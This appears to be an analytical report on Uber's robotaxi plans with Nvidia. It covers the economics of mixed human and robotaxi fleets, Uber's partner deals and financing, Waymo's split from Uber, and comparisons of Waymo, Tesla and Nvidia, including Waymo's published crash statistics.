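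For each request, Uber's app works out which cars could make the trip and how soon each could arrive. A human driver can go almost anywhere, but a robotaxi has to stay inside its operational design domain. If a passenger in downtown Los Angeles wants to go to the airport and the robotaxis can't use freeways, Uber can send a human driver. A company with only robotaxis would have to offer a slow route on surface streets or turn the passenger away.

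Uber also sets the fare and raises it when requests outnumber nearby cars. Higher fares bring more human drivers onto the road within the hour, but they can't increase the number of robotaxis beyond those already bought.

Human drivers clean and refuel their own cars, but robotaxis need depots with chargers and staff, and sharing that work between companies can cause friction. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that Waymo complained about Uber's route planning and the cleanliness of the cars, while Uber complained that it had too little freedom in deploying them. People familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing for a group of Waymo cars getting lost in Atlanta in May. Uber had also written to Waymo about Waymo cars illegally passing school buses.

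The Nvidia fleet will involve Uber, Nvidia and at least one carmaker to supply the vehicles. If a robotaxi stops in traffic with a dirty camera, the depot may have cleaned it badly, the carmaker may have fitted a poor washer, or Nvidia's software may have been too cautious. The companies haven't published how they will divide responsibility for such failures.

### Why human drivers might keep robotaxis busier

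Demand for rides varies through the day, so a fleet large enough for the busiest hour has many idle cars at other times. Human drivers could cover the peaks, so that the robotaxi fleet could be smaller and its cars busier.

This example uses assumed numbers, chosen for simple arithmetic. A city has 200 ride requests an hour for eight hours at night, 600 an hour for twelve hours of the day, and 1,200 an hour for four peak hours, for a total of 13,600 a day. A busy car completes two trips an hour. Each robotaxi costs $100 a day in loan payments, insurance and depot space, however much it drives.

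| | Robotaxis only | Robotaxis and human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 600 | 300 |
| Trips by robotaxi per day | 13,600 | 11,200 |
| Trips by human drivers per day | 0 | 2,400 |
| Trips per robotaxi per day | 22.7 | 37.3 |
| Share of the day each robotaxi is busy | 47% | 78% |
| Fixed cost per robotaxi trip | $4.41 | $2.68 |

The 300 robotaxis in the mixed network can handle every request outside the peak and half of those during it. Human drivers take the other 600 peak requests an hour. Charging needn't reduce the number of trips much, because only 100 robotaxis are needed at night and the other 200 can charge then.

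A company with only robotaxis could also buy 300 cars instead of 600 and keep them just as busy, but 2,400 passengers a day would then have to wait, pay more or use another app. The mixed network keeps those passengers without the extra 300 cars.

The benefit also depends on fleet size. In this example, 100 robotaxis would be busy around the clock with or without human drivers, as long as enough people used the app. The Nvidia fleet will probably be small in 2027, so at first human drivers would help more by keeping waits short and covering trips the robotaxis can't make than by keeping the robotaxis busy.

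The weak point is that the human drivers might leave. In the example, 300 people must be willing to work only four peak hours after robotaxis have taken all the other trips, and many might find that the pay no longer covers the cost of a car. In *Uber Earnings*, Szumski (2026), an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, writes that Uber already has trouble finding drivers in some countries, partly because of high fuel prices. Szumski warns that continued shortages might force Uber to adopt robotaxis faster than it otherwise would and hurt its profit per trip. In the example, losing the human drivers would mean doubling the fleet to serve the same passengers, which would raise the fixed cost per trip by almost two-thirds.

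### Uber's other deals

Uber has agreements with so many developers and carmakers that the Nvidia fleet will compete with several of them inside the same app.

| Partner | Where and when | Announced size | Nvidia computer in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027, 28 cities by 2028 | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Lucid and Nuro | Bay Area in early 2027, Houston later that year | At least 35,000 cars | Yes |
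| Rivian | San Francisco and Miami in 2028, 25 cities by 2031 | 10,000 cars, option on 40,000 more | Probably not |
| Stellantis and Wayve | Production from 2028 | At least 5,000 cars | Yes |
| Zoox | Las Vegas, since November 2026 | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Austin and Atlanta | Not disclosed | No sign of one |
| WeRide | Abu Dhabi and Riyadh | Not disclosed | In its newer cars |
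| Nissan and Wayve | Tokyo pilot, due in late 2026 | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Autobrains | Munich, due in late 2026 | Not disclosed | Yes |

The deal with Lucid and Nuro is the largest firm plan. In July 2025 Uber agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid and planned a fleet of 20,000 cars within six years, with the first rides in 2026, according to Oninvest's *Uber's strong report was not enough to boost its stock*. In April 2026 Uber added $200 million and raised the planned fleet to 35,000 cars, Gil reports. The fleet is to include Lucid's Gravity SUV and its future midsize cars. Uber is also investing in Nuro.

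The driverless tests that began on 24 November are in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all in Silicon Valley. Uber employees are due to get driverless rides before the public launch.

Uber's agreement with Rivian came three days after the Nvidia announcement. *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian* (Chapman, 2026) reported that Uber committed an initial $300 million, subject to regulators' approval. The rest, which would bring the total to as much as $1.25 billion by 2031, depends on Rivian meeting milestones in automated driving by set dates. Uber or its fleet partners are expected to buy 10,000 robotaxis based on Rivian's R2, and can buy up to 40,000 more in 2030. Khosrowshahi praised Rivian for designing the vehicle, computer and software together, so the cars probably won't use Nvidia's computer. The robotaxis will be available only in Uber's app, according to *Uber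 to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

Uber began offering rides in Zoox's cars in Las Vegas in mid-November. Its other partner there is Motional, a Hyundai-controlled developer that signed a ten-year agreement with Uber in 2022.

Outside the United States, Uber had robotaxis in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh by November 2025 and planned to add Dubai, London and Munich, according to TheFly. By August 2026, it also planned to be in Zurich, Madrid and Tokyo by the end of the year. Its other partners include Baidu, Momenta and Pony.ai.

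The Lucid and Stellantis orders come to 40,000 cars with Nvidia computers, all of which could count towards the October 2025 target of 100,000. Uber could therefore get 40% of the way to that target even if no passenger ever rode in a car driven by Nvidia's own software.

### Who buys the cars

The deals differ in who takes the financial risk. Waymo owns the cars that Uber's passengers ride in, so an idle Waymo costs Uber little. Under the Rivian deal, Uber or a fleet partner has to buy the cars and loses money if they stand idle or the software arrives late. Uber could also own cars and pay a developer for the software, perhaps by the mile.

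Uber and Nvidia haven't disclosed who will own the cars in the Nvidia fleet or what Nvidia will charge for its software. Nvidia could afford to buy the first few hundred cars, but it sells computers and software and has shown no interest in owning taxis. It would fit Uber's general plan better if an investor or fleet company owned the cars and leased them to the permit holder.

By August 2025 Khosrowshahi had already spoken to banks and private equity firms about financing robotaxis (Kumaresan, 2025, *Uber CEO Hints At More Robotaxi Partnerships And Strong Investor Demand*). These investors will want to know how much a robotaxi earns per day, how long the cars last and what they would be worth if the software supplier pulled out. The Nvidia fleet has no earnings record yet, so Uber, Nvidia or a carmaker may have to pay for the first cars.

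When Uber's shares fell in August 2025, investors feared that the company would turn from an intermediary into a fleet owner, according to Oninvest. Khosrowshahi replied that Uber's cash flow let it invest aggressively and still return money to shareholders.

Uber has since had more cash, but also more uses for it. Its free cash flow over the twelve months to June 2026 passed $10 billion for the first time, according to Pulse 2.0's *Uber Adds More First-Time Users Than Any Period In Five Years* (2026), and it held $5.4 billion in unrestricted cash and short-term investments. It spent about $3.5 billion buying back shares in the first half of the year, but only $518 million of that in the second quarter. Uber had paused the buybacks because of the Delivery Hero acquisition, according to StatementDog's *優步 (UBER) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), and expected to return to its normal pace within months.

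Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, an account of the August call, puts Uber's bet on automated vehicles at $10 billion, about a year of its free cash flow. At an assumed $80,000 each, 100,000 robotaxis would cost $8 billion. Uber could pay for that over several years, but it would then become a fleet owner, as its investors feared. In the November results, finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy promised demanding criteria for spending on automated driving, as quoted by ABC Bourse.

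### Robotaxis in the 2026 results

Robotaxis are still a tiny part of Uber's business. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber handled 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, and made an operating profit of $1.4 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). If all 700 of the driverless cars Uber expects by the end of the year had worked throughout that quarter, at 28 trips a day each, they would have made 1.8 million trips, about 0.04% of the total. With 2,000 cars, the share would be about 0.13%.

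At that size, robotaxis could lose money on every ride without visibly affecting Uber's profit, so the results can't show whether Uber's robotaxi model works. Khosrowshahi made a similar point in August. In Longport's version of the call, Uber's priority while volumes are small is service quality, followed by how busy the cars are.

Uber's investments in other companies have a more visible effect. Falls in the value of its shareholdings cost it $476 million before tax in the third quarter, equal to about a third of its operating profit. That figure covers all of its holdings and doesn't separate out losses on Lucid or other robotaxi partners. Still, a stake in a struggling carmaker can reduce Uber's earnings long before the robotaxis enter service.

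### Many suppliers or one strong one

Uber's management argues that having many suppliers protects it. In August, Uber called Waymo an important partner but planned to add others to depend less on any one company, according to StatementDog. If a regulator suspends one developer's cars after a crash, Uber can send another's. Developers that want passengers from the same app also have a reason to compete on price.

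Waymo, Uber's strongest robotaxi supplier, is already moving away from Uber. In June, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had left Uber's app in Phoenix after a three-year pilot. A month later, Waymo told Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, ending Uber's exclusive access to its cars there. Uber's shares fell more than 4% on the news (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). The existing contract is expected to expire in May 2028 (Huang, 2026, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*), and Uber plans to keep offering Waymo rides until it does (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*).

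Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the Uber arrangement a "crapshoot" for riders because they can't be sure of getting a Waymo, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). This uncertainty is inherent in a mixed network, because when Uber fills gaps with human drivers, some passengers who would have liked a robotaxi get a person instead. That gives a developer with a popular brand a good reason to have its own app.

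Uber responded to Waymo's notice by pointing out that it would be free to bring other developers into Austin and Atlanta. Szumski is more concerned. Szumski thinks partnerships in which others own the cars are best for Uber, but that Waymo's habit of entering new cities alone makes Uber more likely to have to finance robotaxis itself and keep them on its books.

Uber and Waymo also want different laws. IT之家 reports that in New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers make at least 85% of the trips on any robotaxi platform during a three-year pilot. A robotaxi-only app couldn't operate under that rule. The rule would also limit Uber's own robotaxis to 2,040 trips a day in the example city, enough to occupy 43 cars. Waymo supported high licence fees for new robotaxi operators, which would burden latecomers such as the Nvidia fleet.

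Szumski's argument seems stronger for the next few years. A choice of suppliers helps Uber only if several of them can run a good driverless service, and most of its partners are still testing or operating on a small scale. If Waymo stays well ahead, passengers can install its app. If three or four developers reach a similar standard, each will find it harder to attract passengers alone, and Uber's position will improve.

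Nvidia is a safer partner for Uber in that it has no ride-hailing app of its own, but it also sells to Uber's competitors, including Bolt and Lyft. Unlike the Rivian deal, the Nvidia plan has not been announced as exclusive, so Uber's data could help improve software that later drives robotaxis on another company's app.

### What the Lucid and Nuro delay means for Nvidia's dates

The Lucid and Nuro service has been delayed by up to three months, from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. A similar delay would move the Nvidia launch from the end of June 2027 to the end of September.

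The delay to the Nuro project is weak evidence that Nvidia's will also be late. The two projects use different driving software, so a fault in Nuro's may not exist in Nvidia's. Both use Nvidia's computer, but nothing public suggests that it caused the delay. The delayed launch was also meant to be driverless, whereas Nvidia can meet its first deadline with a safety operator in every car.

Uber and Nvidia have a shorter schedule than Uber, Lucid and Nuro. They allowed at most 15 and a half months from announcing their plan to opening the service, while Uber, Lucid and Nuro will have taken about 17 to 20 months if they keep to their new date. Uber employees were riding in Lucid's cars with safety drivers about nine months after the Lucid and Nuro plan was announced. The Nvidia plan will be nine months old in mid-December 2026, and the companies haven't yet announced a car or any rides for it.

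The delay is also a reason to be cautious about Uber's city counts. In August, Uber included the San Francisco Bay Area in its list of up to 15 cities that would have robotaxis by the end of 2026, but the Lucid service there won't open to the public until 2027. Uber could still count the area if it treats employee rides as a launch, and counting that loosely could also help the Nvidia plan reach 28 cities.

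Nvidia may benefit from some of the work on the Lucid cars. Uber will already have staff and experience in the Bay Area, and the depots could serve both fleets if they have enough space and suitable chargers. But Uber will also have less reason to hurry the Nvidia launch. If the Lucid service opens on time, Uber will have robotaxis in the Bay Area before the Nvidia deadline, and it expects Rivian's in San Francisco the following year.

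## Waymo and Tesla compared with the Uber–Nvidia plan

Uber and Nvidia want to start in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo is strongest. By September, Waymo had more than 1,200 robotaxis in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026). Tesla, the other large American competitor, has so far launched its driverless service in Texas and Florida.

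### How each company divides the work

Waymo develops its own driving system and runs its own service, but buys its cars from other manufacturers. Tesla makes the car, the chip inside it, the driving software and the app. Uber supplies the app and Nvidia supplies the driving software, but they need other companies for most of the rest.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Uber and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Its own | Its own | Nvidia's |
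| Cars | Bought from carmakers | Its own | Carmaker not named |
| App | Its own, and Uber's in Austin and Atlanta | Its own | Uber's |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras, lidar, radar, ultrasonic |
| Detailed street maps made in advance | Yes | No | Not disclosed |
| Who pays for the cars | Waymo | Tesla, perhaps later private buyers | Not disclosed |

A Waymo car has a detailed map of the lanes, stop lines and traffic lights ahead, so its sensors can focus on whatever has changed. Waymo has to survey each new area first and keep the map up to date. It also has to pay for every car, so its growth depends on keeping those cars busy.

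Tesla's approach is cheaper per car and should make new cities easier to open because they don't have to be surveyed first. But Tesla has opened cities only a few at a time, so something other than mapping must be slowing it down, such as testing or caution. Its cars also have no lidar or radar to supplement the cameras when visibility is poor. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation into crashes in which Tesla's supervised system had been driving in conditions such as sun glare and fog.

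Tesla's strength is manufacturing. Its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. A year's output of these two-seat cars, which have no steering wheel, would exceed the 100,000 robotaxis Uber eventually hopes to have. Tesla may deliver some to private buyers by the end of 2026, which would shift part of the cost to them, but they won't be able to use the cars yet, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*.

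The Cybercab also has a regulatory problem. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab. Tesla asked for more time to answer and got a 30-day extension, to 30 October.

Uber and Nvidia need several companies to be ready at once. If the software, cars, permits and financing each had an 80% chance of being on time, and a delay in one didn't affect the others, the chance of all four being on time would be 41%.

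On the other hand, a company that buys parts from others can change supplier when a part turns out badly. Tesla can't easily do that. Musk told shareholders that the chip in roughly 4 million older Teslas has a hardware bug that cuts its memory bandwidth to an eighth of its successor's, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Tesla has promised driving without supervision in customers' cars in 2027, but on its October earnings call it skipped a question about upgrading those older cars, as Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported. The millions of Teslas already on the road may therefore add fewer robotaxis than their number suggests. (Uber and Nvidia can swap carmakers, but they can't swap the driving software without abandoning the all-Nvidia plan.)

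### Cities, cars and rides since March

| | Around March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo: US cities | 10 | 15 (December) |
| Waymo: cars | About 3,000 | About 4,000 (November) |
| Waymo: driverless miles so far | 221 million (to the end of March) | 271 million (to the end of June) |
| Waymo: rides per week | 500,000 | Perhaps 650,000 (September) |
| Tesla: cities with driverless rides | Austin, in some cars | 8 (December) |
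| Tesla: driverless miles so far | Under 380,000 | About 2 million (to the end of September) |

Waymo's March city count comes from *Nvidia pushes further into the autonomous vehicle space* (Molla, 2026), and both December counts come from *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (TechSpot, 2026). Waymo has also enlarged the areas it already serves, adding nearly 250 square miles in five cities within a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That was about 16% more than the total in Herger's September list.

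The September ride figure is an estimate, because only California publishes a count. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If Waymo's cars elsewhere were equally busy, the whole fleet would have given about 650,000 rides a week. The true number is probably lower, since cars in newly opened cities tend to have fewer customers. Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month is almost certainly too high. It starts from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, which is nearly as many as Hubbard reports for the whole state.

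Waymo's growth has been uneven. In its five main metropolitan areas, it drove about 50 million driverless miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026. In California, it gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, although September set a record, with 50% more rides than in September 2025. Hubbard links the weak summer to a pause in freeway driving that lasted more than two months and ended at the end of July. California's November freeway ban may well cause another dip.

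The share of Waymo's California miles driven without a passenger also rose, from 41.1% in the second quarter to 47.9% in the third. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or may have been preparing new areas for service. Either way, empty miles cost money, partly because Waymo's remote staff had to help a stopped car about once every 200 miles, with or without a passenger.

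Tesla started far behind Waymo but is growing much faster. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles with no supervisor inside by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres). Tesla therefore drove almost a million driverless miles in September, roughly a fifteenth of what Waymo would drive in a month at its March rate of over 4 million miles a week.

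In March most Tesla rides still had an employee in the front seat. Musk had announced in January that Austin's cars would run without one, but the first independent signs that this was true of the whole Austin fleet came in August, from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the cars, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). On 2 November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers rides with no employee aboard, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). None of these cities is in California, so any Tesla rides in the Bay Area presumably still have someone at the wheel. Tesla's mileage totals don't show what share of its rides those are.

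Outside the United States, the strongest rivals are Chinese. Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Pony.ai planned to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026, and WeRide runs driverless cars in Abu Dhabi. US rules bar their software from American roads, but all three companies are Uber's partners, so Uber could launch robotaxis in a city elsewhere with one of them sooner than with Nvidia. Waymo also plans to expand to London, Munich and Singapore.

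### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table converts Waymo's percentages into approximate numbers of crashes, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
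|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated cars. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because each mile is riskier in a crowded city centre than in a quiet suburb.

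Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human injury-crash rate upward, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. But it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than expected. In many of these, a human driver probably hit a Waymo from behind, which better software can only partly prevent.

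Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object to the comparison because Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped and because the worst crashes are rare. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

Waymo replies that comparing the same locations accounts for many differences in driving conditions, though not all. The comparison can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data doesn't include it. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so Waymo could look worse than it should if its cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do. Waymo also says it has driven far enough for statistically reliable results because the difference is so large. That is convincing for injuries in general, but three serious crashes are too few to estimate the risk of a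 death.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo says it chose that comparison to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads. It agrees that a comparison with taxi drivers or sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but says no suitable public data exists.

An outside study found a smaller but still large advantage. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. Counting all of these crashes, Waymo's rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4%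 higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study isn't fully independent, since it had to use Waymo's own mileage figures.

A low crash rate can also hide dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. More cases followed, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The same month, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA also opened an investigation. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway incidents that led to California's ban in November.

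### Why Tesla and Nvidia have no comparable figure

Tesla must also report its robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 in Austin since its service opened in June 2025, but had kept its descriptions of the crashes confidential. Most of those cars had an employee aboard, who may have prevented other crashes, so the number is weak evidence about today's driverless service.

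To calculate a crash rate, researchers also need the mileage for the same cars over the same period. IIHS found that only Waymo provided this. Tesla has since announced some driverless mileage totals, but it would need to break them down by city and month for a proper comparison.

Two million miles would be enough for a rough first result. Human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over that distance at the human rate Waymo uses for Austin, compared with one at Waymo's own rate there. But human drivers would probably have had no serious-injury crashes in 2 million miles, so a robotaxi record without any would prove very little.

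Nvidia's software has no such record because it hasn't yet carried passengers in driverless cars. Its supervised miles in Mercedes cars can't substitute for one, because the drivers prevent some crashes and share responsibility for others.

The first useful evidence could come fairly soon after Uber removes its operators. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Los Angeles have about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles. Under the rule used earlier for deaths, the Nvidia fleet would need to drive about 1.2 million miles without an injury crash to show that it does better. A hundred cars could drive that in three months, but it would probably take longer because even Waymo's cars have about one injury crash in that distance. The same test for serious injuries would take 20 million miles, or four years for the same hundred cars.

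### Can a late entrant catch up?

Molla reported in March that Musk doesn't expect Nvidia to put competitive pressure on Tesla for at least five years. After Nvidia presented Alpamayo in January, Musk argued that self-driving software mostly works long before it can handle the long tail of rare situations. He said carmakers would then need several more years to build the cameras and computers into large numbers of cars.

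Huang argues that no single company has to do all of this. He called Nvidia "a platform company" with "a rich ecosystem", meaning that carmakers, software developers and ride services can each specialise and share the cost of the common parts. Tesla has to pay for everything itself. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.76 billion on research and development, 69% more than a year earlier, although that includes work on its humanoid robots.

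Both men are promoting their own products. Molla thinks the dates in Nvidia's agreements suggest competition will arrive much sooner than Musk expects, but those dates are forecasts. Sriram calls Waymo the early leader but thinks Tesla's factories and money could change that. Szumski, the Morningstar analyst, thinks Waymo's expansion may force Uber to finance more cars itself. If so, a late start would also cost Uber more.

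The best evidence for Huang's side is Motional's launch of driverless rides through Uber in Las Vegas on 2 December, although Waymo and Zoox were already charging for rides there. TechSpot notes that Motional has no passenger app, so it could start with a small fleet and leave Uber to find the customers, as Nvidia hopes to do. But Motional had been testing with Uber in Las Vegas since 2022, with a safety operator in the car.

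Tesla's experience gives reasons for both doubt and optimism about the plan's timeline. Although Tesla had worked on its software for about a decade, it took about 14 months to go from its first public rides in Austin to a fleet there that apparently had no employees aboard. After it removed the employees, its driverless mileage grew about fivefold in two months. A newcomer could therefore seem far behind for a long time and then expand quickly.

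Musk's point about carmakers looks stronger than his point about software. Nvidia's driving software is already in Mercedes cars, but Mercedes hasn't given a production date for a Level 4 version. Stellantis announced robotaxis with Nvidia's software for 2028, though Nvidia has since listed Stellantis as a partner of Wayve. Waymo became the market leader with only about 4,000 cars, so to compete, Nvidia needs a few thousand vehicles rather than millions, in places where it has permission to run them.

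Five years therefore seems too long an estimate for Nvidia's first driverless rides, but it may be about right for serious competition with Tesla. The two services may not compete in the same city for a while, because Tesla has no driverless service in California and Uber and Nvidia have named no cities outside the state.
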